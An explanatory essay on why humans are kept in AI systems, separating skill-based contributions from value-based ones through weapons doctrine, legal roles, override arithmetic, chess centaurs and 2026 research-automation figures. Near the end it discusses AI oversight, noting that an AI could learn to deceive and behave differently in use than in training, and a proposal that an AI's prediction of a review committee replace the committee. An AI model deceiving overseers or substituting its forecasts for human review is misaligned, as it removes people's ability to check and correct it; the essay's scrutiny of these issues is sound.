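# Keeping humans in AI systems for their skill or for their values

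## Two reasons to keep a human in an AI system

A hybrid system is one in which humans and artificial intelligence (AI) jointly produce decisions or work. Examples include a radiologist reading scans alongside a detection program and a soldier authorising each shot of an automated gun. People who design or regulate such systems usually want a human involved for one of two reasons. The first is skill, since the human may improve the work by catching mistakes or using knowledge the machine lacks. The second is values, since the human may be there to refuse things that the machine does well but people find unacceptable. The two reasons are easy to confuse because they tend to put the same person in the same role, but one can disappear while the other remains.

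The best-known picture of a hybrid system comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult chess software on a PC before choosing a move. Kasparov called this "advanced chess". The idea, he explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), was that computers are strong where people are weak, and vice versa. Such a team later became known as a "centaur", after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body, because the human directs and the machine supplies the power. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, applied the idea to armies. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that machine intelligence is "brittle", excellent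 in narrow tasks and bad outside them, while human intelligence adapts, so the two together beat either alone. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, instead expect military teams in which the AI is the head and the humans are the body.

The centaur argument is an argument about skill. Nobody at León needed a human to judge whether checkmate was a worthy goal. What the human adds in such a case is a *competence contribution*: the improvement in task performance that comes from having the human in the system. On any agreed measure of performance it is a simple difference,

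competence contribution = performance of human and machine together − performance of the machine alone,

and it can be negative. The human's own unaided score does not appear in it. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, report work with the Mayo Clinic on readmission risks among transplant patients, in which the combined model came first, the algorithm alone second and the human experts last. Even the best expert did much worse than the algorithm, and the experts' intuition still improved it. So a person can lose to a machine and go on being useful to it. In this design the intuition goes into the model itself, which means that experts can contribute a good deal without having any power to stop anything.

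A *value contribution* is what a human adds by judging whether goals and outcomes are acceptable, regardless of how well the task is done. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of medical life support, where the family and doctors decide whether to keep the patient on the machines even though no one thinks they could do the machines' job better.

### A test that separates them

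One way to sort the reasons for keeping a human in an AI system is to ask which would still apply if the machine did the task better in every case. Reasons that would no longer apply are about the human's competence, and any that remain are about something else.

In April 2016, CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) asked what role people would still want humans to play in the use of such weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, if they had all the technology they could imagine. It also warned against basing a ban on the limits of current machines, because those limits change. *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (Scharre, 2017) gave an example of such a change. The Go program AlphaGo, which beat the top human player in 2016, had learned from 30 million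 human moves. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games, and after three days of playing itself it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to zero.

In this test, "better" has to mean that the machine alone does better than the human and the machine together. Otherwise the Mayo Clinic experts would fail the test even though they are still useful. "The task" has to be something one can score without first settling what is acceptable, such as accuracy of aim, survival or repayment of a loan. If doing the task well already included respecting everyone's values, a machine that did it better in every case would by definition leave nothing to object to, and the test would be empty. Whether a machine might also come to judge acceptability better than people do is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the human is there because she knows what people want,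 because she can check that the machine has learned it, or because the decision is hers to make.

### Three roles in the use of weapons

Scharre describes three roles for the human operator in today's weapon systems. As *essential operator*, the human is needed for the weapon to complete an attack accurately and effectively. As *moral agent*, the human makes value-based judgments about whether force is appropriate, for instance whether the military need to destroy a target outweighs the harm to bystanders. As *fail-safe*, the human can alter or halt the weapon's operation if it begins to fail, or if circumstances change so that the attack is no longer appropriate.

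His example of all three at once comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15Es went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a weapon that an officer in the aircraft steers using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later clearly showed an Orthodox church and no radar.

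Scharre reads the crew's decision partly as a moral judgment that the target was not worth the likely damage. But the case does not cleanly separate moral judgment from skill, because there was no visible radar to hit. Even a commander who cared nothing for churches would have considered the attack a waste of a weapon, and a machine with better target recognition might have broken it off too. In a case that isolated the human's role as moral agent, the radar would be there, next to the church, and the crew would have to decide whether to fire anyway.

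In practice, a human can also fill some of these roles without the others. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, but a crew that can watch the target and abort could still act as moral agent and fail-safe. An airline pilot is now largely a fail-safe. Scharre expects automation to take over the essential operator's role in many settings, and thinks the other two may be far harder to automate. He argues for the moral agent partly on the grounds of human moral and legal judgment, an ability that a machine might one day match, and partly on the grounds of responsibility and accountability, which are not abilities in that sense. At a 2019 event covered by Stanford News (2019), he put the second point in legal terms, saying that the laws of war bind people and that an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than a rifle is. That reason passes the test, because making a weapon more accurate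 does not make it a legal agent.

The essential operator belongs under competence and the moral agent under values. The fail-safe is harder to place. Scharre notes that when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, the human operators did not prevent the first errors but did regain control before the errors multiplied. They contributed to performance, as does the operator of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The C-RAM operator confirms that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. But "no longer appropriate" in Scharre's definition covers more than malfunction, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) define the human fail-safe by its purpose of preventing breaches of international humanitarian law. Such breaches can result from mistaking a bus for a tank or from hitting the intended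 target when doing so kills too many civilians, so the fail-safe serves both competence and values.

### Nine roles in the loop

Law outside the battlefield gives humans many more jobs. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why policymakers might require a human in an algorithmic decision. They present the list as illustrative, and one person may fill several roles at once. The table sorts their list and Scharre's using this report's own categories.

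| Role | What the human is there to do | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Essential operator | Make the weapon work accurately | Competence |
| Moral agent | Judge whether force is appropriate | Values |
| Fail-safe | Halt a failing weapon or an attack that has become inappropriate | Either |
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit results to the individual case, counter bias | Competence, with values mixed in |
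| Resilience | Take over or shut down when automation breaks | Mostly competence |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Values, but no refusal |
| Dignitary | Show respect to the person affected | Values, but no refusal |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Values if the human has real power, otherwise neither |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Neither |
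| Friction | Slow the system down | Neither alone; can help both |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Neither |
| Interface | Link users to the system | Mostly competence |

Most people think of the human's role as correction, which can matter a great deal. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud with no human involved, and a later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers added. A better program would shrink it. Bias correction fits less neatly under competence, because its definition includes results that are statistically accurate but run counter to social values, which greater accuracy would not fix.

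Two of the roles under values don't involve judging the machine's output. A human who explains a prison sentence to the prisoner needs to understand the decision, but doesn't need to be able to change it. The strong version of the dignity argument requires only that a human take part. These reasons can pass the test. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than any judge, a court might still want the judge for dignity and justification. But these reasons only support having a human present, not giving that human the power to reject the machine's output.

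It is fair to hold the human in an AI system responsible if she has the authority, information and time to decide. If not, she is what the legal literature calls a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

The warm body role keeps people employed, and people value employment in itself. Crootof and colleagues cite the law professor Frank Pasquale's argument that meaningful work matters to self-worth and to the governance of communities. That may be a good reason to keep people employed, but it gives no reason to think that their presence improves the decision or protects anyone the decision affects. Patients would be worse off, for example, if protecting doctors' jobs led to more injuries.

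### One physician, two kinds of override

Crootof and colleagues mention a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption can be wrong because the hospital has no blood, or because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusion on principle. They class both cases as situational correction, but the two differ, as an example with invented numbers shows.

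Suppose an operation carries a 2 percent risk of death if blood is available and 10 percent if it isn't, while a drug treatment carries 5 percent either way. The program assumes blood is available and recommends the operation. The physician knows the blood bank is empty, so she overrides the program and prescribes the drug, which cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5. She has corrected an error by the program's own criterion, survival.

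On Tuesday the blood bank is full and the program's 2 percent figure is correct. The patient refuses transfusion, so the physician overrides the program again and prescribes the same drug. The chance of survival is three percentage points lower than under the recommended plan, but anyone who accepts that patients may refuse treatment will think she did right.

The two overrides look alike in the hospital's records. Together they lower the risk of death by an average of one point per override, and the physician's defenders will cite that figure. Once an engineer connects the program to the blood bank's inventory, overrides like Monday's are no longer necessary and only those like Tuesday's remain. An auditor who counts deaths would then find that she makes things worse whenever she intervenes. The audit would be accurate, but it would not be a reason to take away her power to override. A better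 program might foresee the refusal from the patient's file, but greater accuracy about survival could never show that the refusal was a mistake.

Arguments for keeping a human for their skill and for their values are easily confused, because the person, the action and the line in the records are the same and only the reason differs. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) says that discussions of military AI often blur technical performance and ethical judgment. Scharre (2015), for example, claims that combat will always require human judgment, but much of the support for this claim is the brittleness of machines, which cannot justify "always", and the essay allows for an exception if neural networks or similar methods advance far enough. Self-interest adds to the confusion. Crootof and colleagues observe that professions that want to protect their jobs tend to present the case as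 one about catching errors. Official language is also unclear. American policy refers to "appropriate" human judgment over autonomous weapons, and Deveraux (2026) was still urging the Department of War to define what that means.

### The value veto

On Tuesday, the physician used a *value veto*, the power to refuse an AI's action, plan or goal because it conflicts with human values. One way to tell it from error correction is to ask what would make the human withdraw the objection. Someone correcting an error should give way once the machine turns out to have had the facts right. On Monday, a delivery of blood would have settled the matter. With a value veto, the human can accept all the facts and forecasts and still refuse, because the objection is to the goal or to what would be sacrificed to reach it.

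A veto can stop an action, but it does not by itself put anything better in its place. The person who refuses can also still be responsible for what follows. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* argues that commanders who hold back and thereby accept foreseeable, avoidable harm do not remain innocent. A person also needs information and time to use a veto well. The 2016 CNAS statement called for humans to have enough information about the weapon, the target and the context, and enough time, to make an informed decision about whether an attack is lawful.

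As the machine improves, the human tends to have less time and information. Scharre notes that the pressures that lead armies to automate the operator's work, above all the need for speed, can also make it harder for anyone to act as a moral agent or fail-safe. As long as the human's skill improves the results, the organisation has a selfish reason to pay for her attention, and keeping her veto adds little extra cost. Once she no longer improves them, each pause for her approval adds an expense with no benefit that the organisation measures, and a rival without such pauses avoids that expense.

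## How the human's contribution to performance runs out

A human who is worse than the machine can still improve its results, as the Mayo Clinic's transplant experts did. But she can stop improving them even if her skill stays the same, because her contribution depends on how many of the machine's errors remain for her to correct and how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### The arithmetic of overriding

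Suppose an AI answers questions that each have one right answer, and a human looks at every answer and either lets it stand or replaces it. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that the human turns into right answers, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The team is right whenever the AI was right and she left the answer alone, or the AI was wrong and she corrected it:

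team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, gives her competence contribution:

competence contribution = (1 − a)c − af

So she helps only if

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The left side measures how well she tells the AI's errors from its right answers. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to override each yes-or-no answer would have a ratio of 1. The right side is the odds that the AI is right, which are 9 when it is 90 percent accurate and 99 when 99 percent accurate.

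If a human corrects 60 percent of the AI's errors and changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, the ratio of the first rate to the second is 12. In the table, this ratio stays at 12 as the AI improves.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Ratio needed to help | Accuracy of the team | Her contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 88% | +8 |
| 90% | 9 | 91.5% | +1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 93.25% | −1.75 |
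| 99% | 99 | 94.65% | −4.35 |

A human who fixes 60 percent of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of its right ones stops helping when the AI's accuracy passes about 92 percent. Beyond that point, she spoils more right answers than she fixes wrong ones. If the AI is 80 percent accurate, 200 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and she fixes 120 of them while spoiling 40 of the 800 right ones. If it is 99 percent accurate, only 10 are wrong, and she fixes 6 while spoiling about 50. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results from a decent test are false alarms because nearly everyone tested is healthy. Even a human who fixed every error of the 99 percent accurate AI would do harm if she spoiled more than about one in 99 of its right answers.

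Holding *c* fixed may overstate her contribution, because the errors that a better AI stops making could well be the easy ones, which she would have caught. On the other hand, she can respond to a better AI by overriding it less. If she never overrides, her contribution is zero. Someone who knew exactly how far to trust herself would override only where she was sure, so as the AI improved she would step in less and less often, and her contribution would shrink towards zero without becoming negative. A negative contribution therefore means that she misjudges when to intervene, and that judgment is a different skill from doing the task.

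The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If an error by the AI is *k* times as bad as a right answer spoiled by the human, the ratio she needs falls to a/(1 − a) divided by *k*. Suppose the AI's errors are missed tumours, her mistaken overrides lead to unneeded follow-up scans, and a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as an unneeded scan. Then she needs a ratio of about 5 against the 99 percent AI, and hers is 12, so she is well worth having. This delays the point at which she stops improving the results but doesn't prevent it, because against an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time she would need a ratio of about 50.

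### What experiments found up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether such teams work. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier experiments. The researchers registered their plan in advance, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size measures how much the combination gained or lost in standard deviations, so that results on different scales could be averaged.

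The human-AI combination did worse on average than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than the human alone, by 0.64. Which comparison matters depends on whether the AI could do the job by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the comparison with the human alone is the useful one where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or where the AI does not fit human values.

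The results depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone, and this difference matters more than the average. In experiments where the human was better, the pair did better than either alone, beating the human by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations, so the human's competence contribution was negative.

In one set of experiments, adding a human to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, although the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same. Participants saw the AI's prediction and then decided for themselves. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent,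 and the two together 90 percent.

By the formula, if people's overrides lowered the AI's accuracy from 73 to 69 percent on the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5 percent of its right answers, and more if they also fixed some of its errors. To raise its accuracy from 73 to 90 percent on the birds, they must have fixed at least 63 percent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, the human's ratio tends to be lowest where the machine is ahead. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the meta-analysis shows the pattern but doesn't test its cause.

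Performance also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI pair did 0.27 standard deviations worse than its better member alone. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it did 0.19 better. That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the difference comes from how the work was divided. In most decision experiments, the AI and the human each made the whole decision and the human then had the last word, whereas creation tasks allow each to do the parts it does best. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their gain of 0.22 is also too uncertain to rely on. Giving people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference.

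These results are a limited guide to work outside the laboratory. Many participants were crowdworkers, results varied enormously between experiments, and the selection rule excluded tasks that neither party can do alone. The results are also dated, because the search closed seven months after the release of ChatGPT and few of the experiments tested people working with generative AI. Whether the pair gains or loses should still depend on who is stronger, because that follows from the arithmetic for any machine. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks will move from the group where the pair gained to the group where it lost.

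### A later test with a stronger model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used a rule to choose between the human's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was, instead of letting the human decide when to override the AI. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, and more than 420 people recruited online supplied the human answers.

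The researchers dropped one of the nine sources from the combination tests because the AI got 98.3 percent of its questions right, which left almost no room for improvement. On the remaining questions, the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9 percent of the time, the AI 68.9 percent, and the best combination of the two 69.3 percent. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of only 0.4 points from zero. Xu and colleagues estimated that it had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

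The result was poor for two reasons. First, people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have brought the team to about 78 percent. Second, the rule was far from perfect, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence did not separate its errors from its right answers any better than chance. The rule used the AI's answer for 93 to 99 percent of the questions.

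By the same figures, if there had been no rule and the human's answer had replaced the AI's every time, it would have fixed roughly 29 percent of the AI's errors and spoiled roughly 40 percent of its right answers. The ratio of those two rates is about 0.7, and it would have to exceed 2.2 to improve on an AI of this accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the AI was least sure by showing them its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7. People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had wrong. The gain came mainly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions, which adds nothing to the AI's own performance.

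However, the humans scored slightly higher than the AI on one set of questions, about hidden agendas (83.3 percent against 81.7). People also caught social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed, and a better rule could make use of this difference. The raters were laypeople, and specialists might have added far more on the scientific questions. But GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would leave less for either laypeople or specialists to correct.

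### Chess, from centaurs to engines

The human's contribution to performance has declined further in chess than in any other field where people and machines have openly worked as teams. Chess also has an agreed measure of performance, the result of the game.

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov recalled beating Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before their match at León. At León, where each player had a computer, they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The high point for centaurs came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs running three ordinary computers, and he credited their skill at getting the machines to examine the right positions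 deeply. In terms of the formula, the engines of 2005 still made errors that a person could find, and the two amateurs were unusually good at finding them.

Since then engines have improved so far that a person who overrules one is almost always making a mistake. People who follow computer chess generally think that humans stopped improving the choice of moves at some point in the 2010s. This almost certainly happened, but the evidence for any particular year is weak. A proper test would enter the same engine on the same hardware twice, once with a human and once without, and play many games. Freestyle tournaments instead let teams bring whatever computers and programs they liked, so a win by either a centaur or an engine could reflect a faster machine.

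The date must also depend on the time allowed, since a human with ten seconds per move would have become useless years before one with three days. If humans still contribute anything, it may be in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation permits engines. Nearly all games between its top players now end in draws, and when both sides play almost without error, a small human contribution would barely change the results. So it is safer to say that the human's contribution became too small to detect than that it reached zero in a given year.

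### Heads and hands

In a centaur, the human directs the machine, but Sparrow and Henschke think that machines will often take over the directing role first. They start from the old observation in AI research that tasks people find hard, such as planning and calculation, are easier to automate than tasks people find easy, such as walking over rubble or picking up an unfamiliar object. If AI "heads" are better than robot "bodies", it makes more sense to replace the people who give orders than the people who do the physical work.

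Sparrow and Henschke point to Amazon's warehouses, where software decides what to ship and where to store it, and tells workers through handheld devices what to fetch. Because the software stores goods wherever it saves time, workers could not find the products without it. Long-haul truckers follow routes that algorithms assign and monitor. Sparrow and Henschke expect that in war, people will go on loading guns, clearing buildings and repairing engines while machines choose the targets. They call such a team a "minotaur", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body.

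Scharre would answer that choosing targets takes a grasp of context that machines lack. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the context often makes the choice simple, for example where every enemy submarine in an area is a legitimate target. They add that people tend to defer to a machine that has been reliable, so some systems that look like centaurs are probably minotaurs already. They suspect that C-RAM, a gun whose operator must approve each engagement, is one of these. An operator who never refuses an engagement has a *c* and an *f* of zero and doesn't change the system's performance. Once the AI is good enough, soldiers who insist on their own judgment lower the system's performance and put themselves and their comrades at risk.

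The two philosophers admit that they overstate the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs. Which one a team is can depend on where one draws its boundary: an AI squad leader might answer to a human officer, and an AI general to an elected government that sets the aims of the war. Their argument dates from 2023 and depends on robots continuing to lag behind software.

Being useful to a system is different from having a say in it. A warehouse worker contributes a lot of competence, since nothing leaves the building without her, yet she is in no position to judge what the system is for. If manual skills are the human skills that last longest, they will not keep humans in positions where they could veto the system's goals. Workers who are hard to replace can refuse to work, which gives them bargaining power over the whole operation but doesn't let them see its individual decisions.

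### What people still add to AI research

AI research involves little physical work, and so far the order there has been the reverse. Machines have taken over much of the execution, while people still set the direction. The field also has the most detailed figures for 2026, although most come from companies describing their own work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) Yet in the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four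 to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

That figure shows that people took part in the work, but it doesn't measure how much they improved it. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the same tasks would have succeeded without intervention, which OpenAI does not report. Some interventions may have rescued a failing task. Others may have been unnecessary, or may have told the agent something about what the researcher wanted that no amount of skill could have supplied. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

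Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure how much of its research Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the resulting R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0 the AI plays no part. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

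Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Outsiders cannot check those records. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI research section of an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the size and framing of a survey on how staff used the models. The index uses a different method, so the criticism does not apply to it directly, but it is a reason to want the same kind of outside check. Even if the index's numbers are right, they describe who does the work and do not measure whether the supervisor of a level 4 task improves the result.

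Two tests in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggest that humans have little left to add once someone has set the goal and how to measure it. In the first, models had to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. In the second, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97 percent. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

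Choosing the goal is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did 64 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the test doesn't measure who chooses better on an ordinary day, because the human had gone wrong in every case. The results do show that models are improving at the kind of choice that people still mostly make. Anthropic sees "research taste", the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, as a human advantage "for now".

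The best outside evidence suggests that the human advantage was still large in mid-2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

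The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met, which surprised most of the collaborators the researchers had polled beforehand. Both papers still received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the human authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

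The agents failed despite receiving plenty of criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, and their self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but they listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. The agents lacked the judgment to see which objection mattered most and the willingness to abandon a failing plan. A human supervisor could supply both in a few minutes, which would be a large contribution of competence with very little work.

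No human researcher worked with the agents, so the study shows that the agents alone left a great deal of room for improvement, but not how much a human partner would have helped. The sample was also small, at two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading and had their own answers to compare it with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in that company's own agent software, failed in much the same ways when it was given one of the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, and the result may not last long given how quickly Anthropic's figures have changed.

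The companies' figures can be reconciled with the rejected papers. A lab can hand a quarter of its research work to a model that would fail at an open-ended project, as long as people have already divided the project into tasks with clear goals. How much human judgment still matters then depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people who only set direction can each steer far more work than before. If Anthropic is right, human taste could remain better than the machine's and still account for a shrinking share of the result. People would also have to review what the machines produce, and Anthropic expects this to become the bottleneck if they cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

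OpenAI says its people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. Judging which ideas will work is a skill, and later results can show whether a model does it better than people do. Deciding whether to halt a system is only partly a matter of skill, because it also depends on which risks people are willing to accept.

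## Whether human values are information, a check or an authority

Deciding which risks are acceptable looks like a job that people could keep however good machines become. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes this case in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He expects the best AI eventually to beat both humans and human-AI teams at tasks with a factual answer, such as judging whether a tumour is cancerous. He thinks the lasting role for humans is judgment, especially where values conflict, as in immigration policy or a dispute between one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet. Such questions have no single right answer, so people would probably keep making the basic value judgments, even if machines applied the rules and sent the hard cases back to them.

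People's answers to a question can be predictable, though, even when the question has no right answer. Nobody can prove that a town's noise curfew should start at ten o'clock rather than eleven, but a good enough model might forecast how the town would vote. If people contribute only their answer, a model that can forecast it makes them as unnecessary on questions of value as on questions of fact. So whether Schneier is right depends on what people contribute when they judge.

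### Three contributions in one refusal

In the earlier example of the patient who refuses a blood transfusion, the hospital has to find out that she refuses. Her refusal is *value information*, meaning knowledge of what people want, and the easiest way to get it is to ask her. If a program could predict her refusal from her file as reliably as she could state it, the hospital would not need to ask, because it would learn nothing new from her answer.

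Someone also has to make sure that the program has the patient's wishes right and acts on them, which is *value verification*. The program may have learned that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood and apply this to a patient who left the faith years ago. Or it may predict a patient's refusal correctly and schedule the operation anyway, because its developers trained it to maximise survival. Even a better predictor would need a human check, since people who cannot tell a good predictor from a bad one have no grounds for relying on either. The human check would become unnecessary only if there were another trustworthy way of checking, which could be a second AI with a proven record or a method of determining what a model is aiming at from its internal workings.

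Finally, *value authority* is the standing to decide a question of values, regardless of who could best predict the answer. A patient has it over her own treatment. Even if her husband has known for thirty years what she would say, he has no right to decide for her while she is awake and competent. An AI that knew her better than he does would have no such right either. She would lose this authority to a more skilled AI only if she handed it over or someone showed that it should depend on skill.

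When the patient says no, she simultaneously informs the hospital, exposes any mistake in its program and exercises her right. Because she does all three together, an argument that AI can replace one of these contributions can easily be mistaken for an argument that it can replace them all.

### Could an AI predict the committee?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described work at Google DeepMind on "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise AI. Much of this work relies on human competence, which may stop being enough. But they also argued that people would need to continue confirming that AI systems act on human values, because values keep changing and humans are "definitionally more accurate" about them than any AI. They thought an AI might predict much of what humans want, but was unlikely to work it out in completely new situations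 without consulting people.

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment that this assumption works only for easy problems. People give different answers in different contexts. They may answer a question one way and then, when asked how such questions should be settled, endorse a method that gives a different answer. If humans were accurate by definition, both answers would have to be right. Steiner also expected AI to become able to predict human behaviour in new contexts. In that case, nobody could count on an AI's ignorance of people to keep it open to correction. (Formal models support him here, since an AI that already knows everything the human knows learns nothing by waiting for her answer.)

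Bridgers replied for the group that "accuracy" had been a misleading word. They meant that a value is a human value only if humans hold it, not that randomly chosen people under time pressure state or apply their values well. If no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action is not in line with human values. Her example was writing a constitution for an AI. People from varied backgrounds would deliberate over a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different scenarios. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could push back where their criticisms contradicted each other.

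Steiner agreed that humans are the source of information about human values, but not that they must therefore review the result. He doubted that better conditions would make people consistent, because their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the argument. He preferred to have the AI learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. He also argued that a review committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict what it would say about a proposal at a given time. Before an important decision, the AI could treat that prediction as the committee's feedback, and if the prediction is accurate, the committee need not meet. Steiner thought this might be safer, since people meeting in a room can be manipulated.

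The DeepMind group replied by asking how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Some human input would be needed to evaluate what the AI had learned. They accepted that less input could be needed once the AI had passed, though values might change and the system might drift. An AI could also learn to deceive, and behave differently in use than in training. They added that their argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, and less about having a person approve each decision as it happens.

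Steiner is right that even if values are human by definition, humans needn't supply the information each time. Pollsters can forecast an election, though its result is by definition whatever the voters chose. But his argument about the committee begins with "if the prediction is accurate", and he gives no way to establish that without people. His rejoinder therefore leaves humans verifying the predictions instead of supplying the information.

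Verifying answers can take far less human work than supplying them. Suppose reviewers compare *n* randomly chosen predictions with what people say and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 checks without a mistake would support 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about one in 1,000, even if the AI makes a million decisions a day.

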